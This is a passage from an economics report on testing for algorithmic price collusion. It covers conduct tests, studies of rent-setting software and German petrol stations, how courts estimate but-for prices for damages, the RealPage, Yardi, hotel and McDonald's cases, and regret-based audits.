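Duarte and colleagues recommend a test that Douglas Rivers and Quang Vuong developed in 2002. The investigator first estimates demand, and uses it to calculate the markup Δₘ that each model m implies for every product. The next step is to subtract these markups from prices and remove the effect of any cost factors in the records. If the model is true, what remains should be unrelated to the instruments z. The investigator measures how far each model falls short of this:

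gₘ = average of z × (p − Δₘ)

Qₘ = gₘ′Wgₘ

Here W is a matrix that puts the instruments on a common scale. With a single instrument, Qₘ is just gₘ² divided by the instrument's variance. A true model has a Q of 0, apart from sampling noise. The test statistic is

T = √n × (Q₁ − Q₂) ÷ σ

where n is the number of observations and σ measures the noise in the difference. If T is above 1.96, model 2 fits significantly better, and if T is below −1.96, model 1 does. Between those values, the investigator cannot choose.

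Because estimates of demand are never exactly right, testing each model separately would, with enough data, reject all of them, including the one that describes the firms' conduct correctly. Comparing the models can still pick out the correct one if its markups are closer to the true markups than the other models' are. Duarte and colleagues liken the comparison to deciding a case on the preponderance of the evidence, and separate tests to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

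The comparison is unreliable when the instruments are weak, that is, when they barely change the markups or change them in the same way under both models and in reality. Duarte and colleagues check for this with a statistic, F, which is large when the instruments clearly contradict at least one of the models. The threshold for F depends on the number of instruments and on a correlation, ρ², calculated from the two models' errors.

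With two to nine instruments, the main risk is that the test will miss a real difference. For two instruments and a ρ² of 0.25, F must exceed 10.7 for an investigator to be confident that the test could detect a difference 95 percent of the time under the best conditions. With a single instrument or with many, the test can also find differences that do not exist. In one simulation with a single weak instrument, a test designed to have a 5 percent false positive rate had a rate of about 15 percent. When Duarte and colleagues applied their diagnosis to the yogurt market, they found that some commonly used instruments were so weak that the test had almost no chance of rejecting anything.

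### When neither model describes the firms

The test selects the better of the two models it compares, even if both are wrong. This is a serious problem for learning agents because the test usually compares independent pricing with joint-profit maximisation, and neither model covers agents that learn independently but imperfectly.

The error can favour the firms. Suppose two Q-learning programs have settled at the monopoly price of 1.925 and leave it unchanged when buyers' alternatives get worse. If the programs were pricing independently, costs must have fallen slightly, from 1.53 to 1.45. If they were maximising joint profit, costs must have fallen from 1 to −3.31, because a joint monopolist with unchanged costs would have raised the price. Independent pricing therefore fits far better, even though both programs are charging the monopoly price.

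A conduct test can also wrongly point to collusion. In Wu and Zeevi's market, sellers with no costs that ignore each other's prices settle at a price of q ÷ (1 − 0.4A), where q is each seller's sales and A measures how closely their price experiments coincide. Independent pricing implies a price of q, and joint-profit maximisation implies q ÷ 0.6. If the investigator uses shifts in demand as the instrument and the programs have had time to relearn, joint-profit maximisation fits better whenever A is above 0.625. For sellers that each try their higher price half the time, A exceeds 0.625 when their experiments match in more than about 81 percent of periods.

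An investigator with the software's logs could calculate A and include the independent learners as a third model. When A is 1, however, the investigator would need a change in one seller's costs to distinguish the learners from a joint monopolist.

### Rents in American apartment buildings

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, ran a test of this kind on YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO), two programs that recommend rents to landlords. RealPage sold YieldStar, and Rainmaker sold LRO until RealPage bought it in December 2017. Property managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the recommended rents.

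The data cover rents and occupancy in 37,216 buildings across 50 metropolitan areas, recorded once a year from 2005 to 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which pricing program. By their count, such software was in use for a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments by 2019.

#### Better forecasting or softer competition

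Pricing software can raise rents without coordination by reacting faster to a boom. In a recession, though, faster reactions should lower rents and fill more apartments, whereas coordination should raise rents and leave more apartments empty. Calder-Wang and Kim compared adopters with non-adopters in the same metropolitan area and quality bracket. Adopters charged about 4 percent less in 2009, during the recession, and about 3 percent more in 2015, during the recovery. The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence of faster reactions. The evidence on occupancy is weaker, since only one of their three statistical methods found a significant increase in 2009.

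Faster reactions would also produce the higher rents in the recovery, so those rents do not show coordination. To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim compared adopters in neighbourhoods where few other apartments used the same program with adopters in neighbourhoods where many did. They estimate that going from no other apartments using the program to all of them using it raises rents by about 4 percent for YieldStar and 7 percent for LRO, and lowers occupancy by about 4 and 6 percentage points. If the programs only reacted faster, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as adoption spreads. Stronger demand in neighbourhoods with many adopters should raise both. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could raise rents and lower occupancy, so Calder-Wang and Kim turned to a conduct test.

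#### The conduct test

For the test, they estimated demand in ten metropolitan areas, including Atlanta and Seattle, using building records and census data on which households rent which kinds of apartment. They then compared a baseline model, in which each adopting owner maximises the profit of its own buildings (profit weight κ = 0), with an alternative in which all users of the same program maximise their joint profit (κ = 1). The instruments measure how many similar apartments compete with each one, judged by age, number of bedrooms and building class. The test does not require a model of how non-adopters behave.

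| Adopters tested | Period | T for joint profit against own profit |
|---|---|---|
| LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| All users after the merger | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| LRO and YieldStar users coordinating with each other | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

Joint-profit maximisation fitted significantly better for users of each program before the merger. The test was inconclusive on whether users of different programs coordinated, and on whether all users did so after the merger. RealPage continued to run the two programs separately, which may explain the result for 2018 and 2019. When Calder-Wang and Kim treated all buildings with the same manager as jointly owned, the pre-merger results for the two programs weakened slightly but remained significant.

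They estimate that joint-profit maximisation raised the monthly rent of an adopter's apartment by an average of $25 in 2019, or 1.4 percent of the average rent in the ten areas. For the 4.2 million apartments that use the software nationwide, this comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. Conference slides by Calder-Wang and Kim from the same month put the effect at $53, but that figure assumes that all of RealPage's users coordinated after the merger, for which the test result was not significant.

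The $25 estimate assumes a profit weight of 1, meaning full coordination. A weight of only 0.1 also fitted significantly better than independent pricing for both programs, and it would imply a much smaller increase in rents. A weight of 1 fitted significantly better than 0.9 for one program, but neither weight fitted significantly better for the other. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any rent increases by non-adopters in response to the adopters' higher rents.

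Calder-Wang and Kim report that their instruments were strong for estimating demand, but they do not report a test for weak instruments in the conduct test. Their procedure combines the instruments into a single predicted difference in markups. Duarte and colleagues found that false positives can be a problem with a single instrument, so the significant results would be more convincing if they were reported with an F statistic.

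#### What the landlords' baseline leaves out

The test cannot show how rents came to look coordinated. Calder-Wang and Kim list several explanations that require no coordination. The software might fail to account for competitors' reactions, or run price experiments in competing buildings at the same time. It might also underestimate how sensitive renters are to price, because rents tend to rise when demand is strong. Each explanation describes a kind of independent learner that the test leaves out. Correlated experiments fit particularly well, because they could affect users of the same program without affecting users of different programs.

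*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), notes that sharing data through the software may change the rents landlords charge even if each maximises only its own profit. An ideal baseline would therefore include landlords who share data but still maximise their own profits separately.

An article published by PYMNTS, which draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, argues that because the number of apartments is fixed, a landlord may leave one empty for a while in case a renter who will pay more turns up. Higher rents and lower occupancy can therefore occur together without coordination. This would not by itself explain why rents rise as more competitors adopt the same program. The article also argues that fixed capacity can explain why the estimated effect is so small. When buildings are nearly full, they cannot take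 in many of the renters who leave a competitor, so landlords gain little by raising rents together.

The baseline also depends heavily on estimated demand. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) used an earlier draft of the same study, which estimated that a 1 percent increase in one building's rent reduced demand for that building by 4.79 percent. The 2026 version's estimate is 3.26 percent. For an owner of one building who prices independently, the profit-maximising markup is 1 divided by this number, so it rose from 21 percent of the rent to 31 percent between drafts. That increase is several times larger than the 1.4 percent effect Calder-Wang and Kim attribute to coordination.

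The White House economists estimated a much larger effect, $70 a month in buildings that use the software, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. They assumed that demand becomes steadily less sensitive to rent as more landlords adopt the software, moving from the sensitivity for one building towards the sensitivity for all buildings together. If a quarter of apartments use the software and costs are constant, this assumption implies rents about 5 percent higher than under independent pricing with the old demand estimates, and about 8 percent higher with the new ones.

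Calder-Wang and Kim's results also depend on whether the baseline removes the software or only the coordination. They estimate that non-adopters' markups were 49 percent too high to maximize their own profit in 2009–2011 and 29 percent too low in 2016–2019. In Seattle in 2009, the software therefore lowered adopters' rents overall, because faster reactions outweighed the small effect of coordination. By 2019, both effects raised rents. The $25 estimate covers only coordination, so it does not measure what renters would have saved without the software.

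### Petrol stations in Germany

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations, where self-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden breaks in how each station set prices. Clark and Ershov describe four measures: how often the station changed its price each day, how quickly it followed competitors' prices, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks occurred in mid-2017, around the time the software reached the market.

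Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that do not. For example, a station that expects higher margins might be more willing to pay for the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument for each station's own decision, because a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption increased margins by about 15 percent. This estimate relies on the assumption that brands which encouraged adoption did not make other changes at the same time that raised margins.

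#### Why stations without competitors are a useful control

Assad and colleagues found that pricing software had a much larger effect on margins at stations with local competitors than at stations without them. Stations without local competitors have nobody nearby to coordinate with, but one would expect the software to raise their margins too if it worked only through better forecasting, which can help any station.

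In markets with two or three stations, they found that margins were almost 40 percent higher where every station adopted than where none did. In a 2020 draft, Assad and the same colleagues had estimated that margins rose 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted, and did not change where only one did. Better forecasting should help a lone adopter too, so the lack of change there suggests that the increase comes from how the stations' programs interact.

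The comparison with monopoly stations does not rule out mistakes that arise only when more than one program is learning. For example, correlated price experiments can mislead programs that compete with each other but not a monopolist's program. Such mistakes could also be more common when every station adopts pricing software. The researchers did not know whether competing stations used the same software, so they could not check whether the effect was stronger for stations that did.

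Their evidence on how stations responded to each other helps somewhat. In markets where all stations adopted, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. A program that ignored its competitors would not do this. Part of the change may come from the method, since faster responses to competitors were one of the signs used to identify adopters, but that would not explain why only responses to price cuts changed. Matching cuts can deter undercutting, but ordinary competitors also match cuts to keep their customers.

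The 40 percent increase is relative to margins in markets where no station adopted the software. Those margins may already include the effect of tacit coordination between managers, in which case the comparison measures only what the software added.

### Testing whether adoption was coordinated

Researchers can also study adoption to test whether firms agreed to use the same software. Harrington (2024) proposes a test based on what the software's developer would want, in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*. His baseline is a market in which each firm decides for itself whether to buy the software, and the developer designs it to earn as much as possible from selling it.

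In Harrington's model, many small firms sell slightly different products at the same constant cost. Each firm's sales are a − bp + dP, where p is its own price, P is the average price of its competitors and a varies with demand. Without the software, a firm must charge the same price whatever the value of a. The software adjusts the price to demand, which gives firms a legitimate reason to buy it.

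A developer selling pricing software to independent firms has no reason to raise adopters' average price. A firm will pay at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it. Higher average prices among adopters would not increase that difference, because their competitors would benefit whether or not they had bought the software. They would reduce it by moving each adopter's own average price further from its most profitable level. If firms agreed to adopt together, the developer would act more like the manager of a cartel and set prices to maximise the adopters' joint profit.

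We can see how the two cases differ by applying Wu and Zeevi's demand formula to many small firms. In this example, a averages 2.5 and reaches 3 in a boom, with b = 1, d = 0.4 and no costs.

| Share of firms using the software | Independent adoption: adopters' average price | Independent adoption: adopters' price in a boom | Coordinated adoption: adopters' average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.56 | 1.84 | 1.65 |
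| 50% | 1.56 | 1.88 | 1.76 |
| 75% | 1.56 | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| 100% | 1.56 | 1.98 | 2.08 |

If firms adopt independently, adopters' average price stays at the static Nash level regardless of how many firms adopt, and non-adopters charge the same on average. If firms coordinate, adopters' average price rises with adoption until it reaches the joint-monopoly price. Non-adopters also raise their prices, but by less.

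The boom column shows why the test needs data from both booms and slumps. Even when firms adopt independently, the developer takes into account that its program will often face copies of itself. As more firms adopt, the developer makes prices respond more strongly to demand, so they rise further in booms and fall further in slumps. An investigator with records only from boom years would find that adopters' prices rise with adoption and could mistake this for coordination.

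#### What happens if the assumptions fail

With linear demand, a firm's most profitable price is a straight-line function of demand conditions, so a firm that adjusts its price to those conditions charges the same on average as one that doesn't. If demand is curved, better adjustment can raise or lower adopters' average price even though every firm decided alone.

The assumption of many small firms means that no single firm's decision to adopt pricing software affects its competitors' prices. It poorly describes two petrol stations on the same road, where one station's adoption may lead the other to charge more. The first station might pay for software that has this effect, and a rising price would then be weaker evidence of an agreement.

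The assumption about the developer matters most for how a court would interpret the result. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a developer might recommend coordinated prices to keep existing customers, who would benefit more as more landlords joined. Prices would then rise with adoption even if no landlord had agreed to anything. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, also recognises that a developer can harm buyers without its customers' request, approval or knowledge. In such a case, the test would correctly detect softened competition but wrongly attribute it to an agreement between the firms.

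Adoption may also be higher where costs or demand are rising for other reasons. This is a problem with the data rather than the model, but it would affect the test in the same way.

The American rental data fit the prediction for coordinated adoption fairly well. Adopters' rents were higher where more apartments used the same program in nearly every year, including the recession. If landlords had adopted the program independently, adopters' rents in a recession should have been lower where more apartments used it. But higher local costs or a developer acting alone could also explain the pattern.

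Harrington (2026) suggests examining the program directly. If raising the adoption rate makes the program charge more under most demand conditions, and not just in booms, its developer probably designed it for firms that had agreed to adopt it. Unobserved local costs don't affect this test because the investigator can change the adoption rate while holding everything else fixed. However, the test requires access to the program, which a plaintiff would normally get only after a court had allowed the case to proceed.

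## How do courts estimate the price without collusion?

A court that awards damages to a cartel's customers has to put a number on the but-for price, the courtroom version of the non-collusive baseline. Harrington, in *Post-Cartel Pricing during Litigation*, gives the standard American formula for each period:

damages = (actual price − but-for price) × quantity sold

The overcharge is the difference between the actual price and the but-for price. If a cartel sold 100 units at 20 when the but-for price was 14, its customers lost 600. Invoices normally show the actual price and the quantity, so the experts argue mostly about the but-for price. This calculation leaves out people who bought nothing because the cartel's price was too high.

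### Comparing periods and markets

The simplest estimate is the average price before or after the cartel. In a case over steam turbine generators, the buyers pointed out that discounts off the list price averaged 11 percent during the conspiracy and 25.33 percent afterwards. On that basis, a generator listed at $1 million cost $890,000 and would have cost about $747,000 without the conspiracy. But this method attributes the whole difference to collusion, even if costs or demand also changed.

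Comparing prices with those in another market can account for changes that affect both. Harrington describes a study in which Can Erutku and Vincent Hildebrand compared petrol prices in Sherbrooke, Quebec, where stations had formed a cartel, with prices in Montreal, where there was no evidence of collusion. They estimated the overcharge at 1.75 cents per litre, the amount by which Sherbrooke's price fell relative to Montreal's after the authorities announced their investigation, allowing for wholesale prices and the season. The method fails if the cartel also raised prices in the comparison market. For instance, a landlord who doesn't use rent-setting software may charge more because neighbours who use it charge more, which would make the estimated rent without collusion too high.

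### Forecasts and cartel indicators

Experts often use regression to estimate how prices respond to costs and demand. In litigation over a vitamin cartel, the economist Douglas Bernheim took account of raw material prices, chemical workers' wages and exchange rates. With cost as the only factor, a forecast fits this equation to the clean period, when the firms were not colluding:

price = δ + β × cost + residual

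The expert then inserts the costs of the cartel period to predict the but-for price. An indicator regression instead fits one equation to all periods and adds a variable D, which is 1 during the cartel and 0 otherwise:

price = δ + β × cost + γ × D + residual

Here γ is the overcharge. The extra data make the estimate of β more precise, but the equation holds only if the cartel raised the price by the same amount in every period and did not change how prices respond to cost.

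A cartel that holds its price steady violates this assumption. Suppose competing firms always charge 2 more than cost. In two years without a cartel, cost is 8 and then 12, so the price is 10 and then 14. In two cartel years, cost is 12 and then 16, but the price stays at 20.

| Cartel year | Actual price | But-for price, forecast | Overcharge, forecast | Overcharge, indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
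| Cost of 12 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of 16 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 6 |

The forecast is correct. The indicator regression estimates the effect of cost from both the clean years, when prices followed cost, and the cartel years, when they did not. It therefore underestimates how much rising costs would have raised the competitive price, and overstates the average overcharge by half. Under its estimate, a customer who bought only in the second year would recover three times its loss.

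The two methods give the same average overcharge for the cartel period if the cartel did not change how prices respond to cost, or if average cost was the same during the cartel as in the clean years. When they disagree, the forecast is not always better. In this example it has to extrapolate, because cost never reached 16 in the clean years. If imports would have capped the competitive price at 16, the overcharge in the second year was 4, not 2.

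Pricing software complicates the choice because it can change how prices respond to demand even without collusion. A forecast fitted to the years before a firm adopted the software would count the software's faster reaction to a boom as an overcharge. In a slump, the same forecast could miss a real overcharge. A better forecast would be fitted to years when the firms already used the software but were not yet coordinating, if there were any.

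### Prices after a cartel ends

Experts more often take their clean data from after a cartel than from before it, because an announced investigation makes the end easier to date than the beginning. But the firms may still be colluding tacitly after the cartel ends. Bernheim used no post-cartel data for vitamins with only two suppliers. For some other vitamins, he discarded the first 12 months after the cartel, in case prices were still returning to competitive levels.

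Harrington shows that post-cartel prices can mislead even if the firms have gone back to competing. Suppose the expert calculates

estimated but-for price = α × average pre-cartel price + (1 − α) × average post-cartel price

If the firms raise the average post-cartel price by x while the lawsuit is under way, estimated damages fall by (1 − α) × x × the cartel's total sales. Each firm therefore has a reason to charge more than the competitive price, even without an agreement. The expert then overestimates the but-for price and underestimates damages.

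The market simulated by Calvano and colleagues illustrates how far the estimated overcharge could fall below the true one. Suppose its two firms charge a cartel price of 1.70 for a year, then compete for a year while the lawsuit runs. The expert estimates the price without collusion by giving equal weight to prices before and after the cartel, and each firm expects to pay single damages on its own sales. The firms would then charge about 1.57 during the lawsuit instead of the static Nash price of 1.473, and the expert would estimate an overcharge of about 0.18 instead of the true 0.227. If the cartel had lasted two years, the firms would charge about 1.67 during the lawsuit, and the estimate would miss more than 40 percent of the true overcharge.

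Harrington finds more generally that the bias is larger when the cartel lasts longer and when there are fewer firms. Using only pre-cartel prices avoids the bias, but after a long cartel those prices are old and often incomplete. In studies he cites, cartels last four to eight years on average.

A learning agent has no information about a lawsuit unless someone supplies it, but its prices can still bias the estimate in the same direction. If managers end an agreement but leave their programs running, the programs may keep charging the prices they learned under it. Discarding the first year of data would help only if the programs relearned their prices within that year.

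### Simulating competition

When there is no suitable clean period or comparison market, an expert can estimate demand and costs and use a model of competition to predict the price. Aron and Welch, economists at a consulting firm, argue in *On the Use of Conjoint Surveys with Market Simulation Analysis* that the result depends heavily on the model, and that experts often assume static Nash pricing without testing it. They write about lawsuits over misleading product claims, but the same problem arises in cartel cases. Aron was an expert witness in one of the cases they discuss.

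In one of their examples, each of two firms sells 1,400 − 200 × its own price + 100 × its rival's price. Suppose each unit costs 4 to produce and the firms form a cartel that charges the joint-monopoly price of 9.

| Expert's assumption | Unit cost used | But-for price | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms would have competed by setting prices | 4.00, from records | 7.33 | 1.67 |
| Firms would have competed by setting quantities | 4.00, from records | 8.00 | 1.00 |
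| The observed price is itself the static Nash price | 6.50, inferred from the price | 9.00 | 0 |

The last row shows why an expert in a cartel case needs independent information about costs. Aron and Welch describe simulations that infer costs by assuming observed prices are static Nash prices. An expert who applied this method to prices from the cartel period would count the whole overcharge as cost.

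Researchers have tested such simulations by comparing the prices they predicted after mergers with actual prices. Aron and Welch report results from two of these tests. In the first, Aviv Nevo simulated General Mills' purchase of the Chex cereals, and Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken later checked his predictions against actual prices. The second is Craig Peters's study of five airline mergers.

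| Product or merger | Predicted price increase | Measured price increase |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerios | 1.1% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Honey Nut Cheerios | 0.8% | 3.5–10.5% |
| Wheaties | 0.1% | 2.6–2.7% |
| Chex | 12.2% | Under 1%, not statistically significant |
| One airline merger | 20.8% | 16% |
| Another airline merger | 7.6% | 11.8% |

Peters's simulation was most accurate for the two airline mergers in the table. Its errors for the other three were statistically significant, with one prediction too high and two too low.

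Some of these errors may matter less for but-for prices than Aron and Welch suggest. If prices rose more than predicted because the merged firm and its rivals began to coordinate, the simulation could still have been right about the price without coordination, which is the price a cartel case requires. Miller and Weinberg's results for American beer fit this explanation. But coordination does not easily explain why Chex prices barely rose.

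A good fit to past prices is not enough to validate a model either. In 2021, Miller and Weinberg, with Gloria Sheu, published a second model of the beer market, in which one brewer leads and others follow. According to Aron and Welch, both models fitted observed prices reasonably well. But their estimates of the merger's effect on prices differed by 12 percent for Miller beer and by more than 76 percent for Coors.

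### What stays in the but-for world

The but-for world leaves out only the unlawful conduct, so it includes whatever the firms would lawfully have done instead. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), an appeal over Atlantic City hotel prices, the Third Circuit repeated the American rule that parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement, because each firm may be pursuing its own advantage. A but-for price can therefore reflect lawful tacit coordination and be well above the static Nash price.

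Suppose the two firms in the 2020 market agree to charge 1.70, but their programs would have learned to charge 1.60 without any agreement. Buyers can then recover 0.10 per unit, less than half of the 0.227 gap between the agreed price and the static Nash price. If the programs would have reached 1.70 by themselves, buyers recover nothing, even if they can prove the agreement. Firms that did conspire could therefore use evidence that learning agents coordinate spontaneously to reduce the damages they owe. This defence would fail where the law also prohibits spontaneous coordination, as the German and Italian provisions discussed by Inderst and Thomas may do.

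### Matching the estimate to the violation

An expert's estimate must also remove only the effects of the conduct at issue in the case. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable television subscribers in the Philadelphia area alleged that Comcast had reduced competition by acquiring neighbouring cable systems. They offered four explanations of how this raised prices, but the trial judge accepted only one for the class action, that Comcast had deterred rivals from building competing networks. The subscribers' expert had estimated damages of about $876 million by comparing Philadelphia prices with prices in other counties, but the model did not separate the effects of the four explanations. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the subscribers could not proceed as a class on that basis, because a damages model must measure only the harm from the theory of liability that the court has accepted.

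This requirement could be hard to meet in a pricing-software case. If a court accepts only the claim that landlords unlawfully shared confidential data, the change in rents after they adopted the software would also include the lawful effects of better forecasting.

American courts require less proof of the amount of harm than of its existence. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Story Parchment v. Paterson* (1931). In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), it allowed juries to make a reasonable estimate from relevant data, but not to speculate, because a wrongdoer should bear the uncertainty it has caused. The 2014 European directive on antitrust damages goes further by presuming that cartels cause harm unless the infringer proves otherwise. It also lets national courts estimate the amount when precise measurement is excessively difficult.

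The lenient standard does not help American plaintiffs who cannot show any overcharge. A jury can still settle on a figure if the choice of but-for world changes the estimated overcharge from 5 percent to 3 percent, but a change from 2 percent to zero puts the existence of harm in doubt. This could easily happen with effects as small as the 1.4 percent of rent that Calder-Wang and Kim attribute to coordination.

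### What to remove in a pricing-software case

Lawyers could describe the but-for world for pricing software in at least three ways.

| What the expert removes | What firms do instead | What the overcharge includes |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Managers set prices themselves | Coordination and every other effect of the software |
| Shared confidential data | Each firm's program uses its own data and public information | Any effect of pooling the data, including better forecasts |
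| The agreement | Each firm decides alone whether to use the software and what to share | Only what the agreement added |

A baseline that removes the software usually removes too much, since firms may lawfully use it. The Third Circuit wrote that using algorithms for commercial activity is not inherently wrong. Earlier prices set by hand may still be the best data available. If so, the expert has to subtract the software's lawful effects from the price difference.

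A but-for world that removes only the shared data fits several recent rulings better. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies alleged pooling of confidential data as a significant variable in these cases. But if no firm ever used the program without pooled data, there are no such prices to observe. An expert could retrain the program on each firm's own data, but the results would then be sensitive to settings and partners, as simulations have shown.

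Removing the agreement follows the legal question most closely when the agreement is the violation. It also requires the most guesswork, because the expert would have to estimate how many firms would have bought the same program and supplied the same data on their own. If all of them would have done so, the agreement caused no overcharge.

### Where the cases stand

#### Atlantic City and Las Vegas hotels

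On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reinstated the suit by Atlantic City hotel guests. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss. The Ninth Circuit had ruled for Las Vegas hotels in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case in April 2026. Much of the Atlantic City dispute was about what the guests had alleged. The trial judge found no claim that the software pooled the hotels' data, but the Third Circuit pointed to an allegation that the software processed each hotel's data "along with" competitors' data.

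The guests have not yet proved their allegations, and the price without collusion would be hard to estimate. They allege that between 2019 and 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms and charged 25 percent more for them. American consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over those years, so the alleged increase is only about 9 percent after inflation. The guests also allege that the hotels wanted to recoup years of losses, so earlier rates may have been unusually low. One defendant, Hard Rock, opened in 2018 and has no earlier prices for comparison.

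There is no obvious collusion-free period to compare against either. The hotels adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018, while the alleged conspiracy period began in mid-2018. The Third Circuit reasoned that collusion could have started well after adoption, because such tools adapt as competitors add data. This reasoning makes the claim more plausible but leaves an expert without a definite starting date. According to the complaint, the software company Cendyn told hotels that they would get much higher prices with its platform than by pricing independently without it. An estimate based on that comparison would measure the software's whole effect, and could fail the *Comcast* requirement if the court accepted only the claim about shared data.

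#### Yardi

Two courts have reached different results on rent-setting software from Yardi. In October 2025, a California court granted summary judgment to the defendants in *Mach v. Yardi*, deciding the case without a trial. Inside Class Actions calls this the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach that stage. Yardi (2025) says it won because the court found that its software does not and cannot use clients' confidential prices in its recommendations. If so, removing shared data from the but-for world would not change prices, so the overcharge from data sharing would be zero.

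A separate suit, *Duffy v. Yardi*, continues in federal court in Washington state. A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024) reports that the judge ruled collusion through an algorithm can be illegal per se, so renters need not prove that it harmed competition. They would still need a but-for rent to claim damages. Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reports that in October 2026 the judge largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and let the renters seek evidence from landlords. Records of what each landlord supplied to the program, and how it set rents before using the program, could help an expert estimate the but-for rent.

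#### RealPage

Renters' main federal class action against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million, which a Tennessee court approved in October 2026, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The court had to decide only whether the settlements were fair and adequate, not what rents would have been without collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies that coordination cost American renters about $1.26 billion in 2019 alone, more than the settlements' total. But a settlement also reflects the risk of losing at trial, so one cannot calculate the but-for rent from it.

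Government cases against RealPage continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a ruling that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can seek fines and injunctions, but that the private settlements bar claims on behalf of their residents. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 29, 2027 trial date in a separate case the District has in its own superior court. RealPage has settled with the US Justice Department and denies breaking antitrust law. Claims Journal's *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions* (2026) reports that RealPage persuaded a federal judge in September 2026 to block a New York law against landlords' use of algorithmic pricing.

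Courts have had few chances to decide which but-for world applies to pricing software. In *Antitrust Injury and Damages in Algorithmic Collusion Cases*, Kully (2025) expected them to face new questions about injury and damages, including what part algorithms play in setting competitive prices.

#### McDonald's

A proposed class action filed in Chicago in October 2026 alleges that McDonald's pressures its franchisees to follow a "pricing engine" that raises menu prices. According to the suit, independent owners run 95 percent of the company's American restaurants. McDonald's says that franchisees set their own prices and that its technology does not coordinate them.

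The but-for price here depends on whether restaurants under the same brand would have competed with each other. Daniel Francis, who teaches antitrust law at New York University, told Reuters that such restaurants do not plausibly compete with each other, because their competitors are other chains. If he is right, removing the pricing engine could change prices only in ways other than by creating competition between them. But if nearby franchisees would have undercut each other, the but-for price of a Big Mac could be lower than the actual price even if rival chains' prices stayed the same.

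## Can collusion be tested without a benchmark price?

A court that awards damages needs a but-for price, but a regulator may only want to know whether sellers are competing. Researchers have proposed several tests for this that don't calculate a competitive price. Each test still relies on a non-collusive baseline, because it compares the sellers' conduct with a description of how competing sellers behave.

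| Test | What the tester needs | Conduct that counts as non-collusive |
|---|---|---|
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and pricing probabilities, and a range for its costs | Charging close to the most profitable price, taking rivals' prices as given |
| Robust screen for auctions | Every firm's bids | Bids that some cost and some information could justify, with no reaction to past conduct |
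| Retraining one program | Control of the programs, or one firm's recent records | A strategy that a newly trained program cannot improve on |
| Strategy graph | Each program's reply to every possible situation | Going straight back to the usual price after a disturbance |

### Calibrated regret

A regret audit measures how much profit a seller missed. Suppose a seller with unit cost c charges pₜ in round t, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p, given the prices its rivals actually charged. Its profit at p would have been uₜ(p) = (p − c)·xₜ(p). Let σ be a replacement rule, which assigns a substitute to each price or leaves it alone. Calibrated regret over T rounds is the average gain from the best such rule:

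R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Best-in-hindsight regret is weaker because it considers only replacing every price with the same one. An example from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* shows why the difference matters. Each buyer's values for two products are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the buyer chooses whichever product offers more value above its price, or neither. One seller has a unit cost of 0.10 and can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Its rival always charges 0.66.

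If 0.30, 0.60 and 0.66 are the only permitted prices, the seller's possible profits, averaged over all rounds, are as follows.

| Buyers | Price charged | Profit at 0.30 | Profit at 0.60 | Profit at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value (25% of rounds) | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| All others (75% of rounds) | 0.66 | 0.108 | 0.171 | 0.158 |
| Everyone | – | 0.128 | 0.171 | 0.158 |

The seller earns 0.020 + 0.158 = 0.178. The best single price, 0.60, would have earned only 0.171, so the seller's best-in-hindsight regret is −0.007 and it appears blameless. But its calibrated regret is 0.013, because it would have earned that much more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and leaving 0.30 alone. Best-in-hindsight regret misses this loss because the seller's gain from charging low-value buyers a suitable price more than offsets it.

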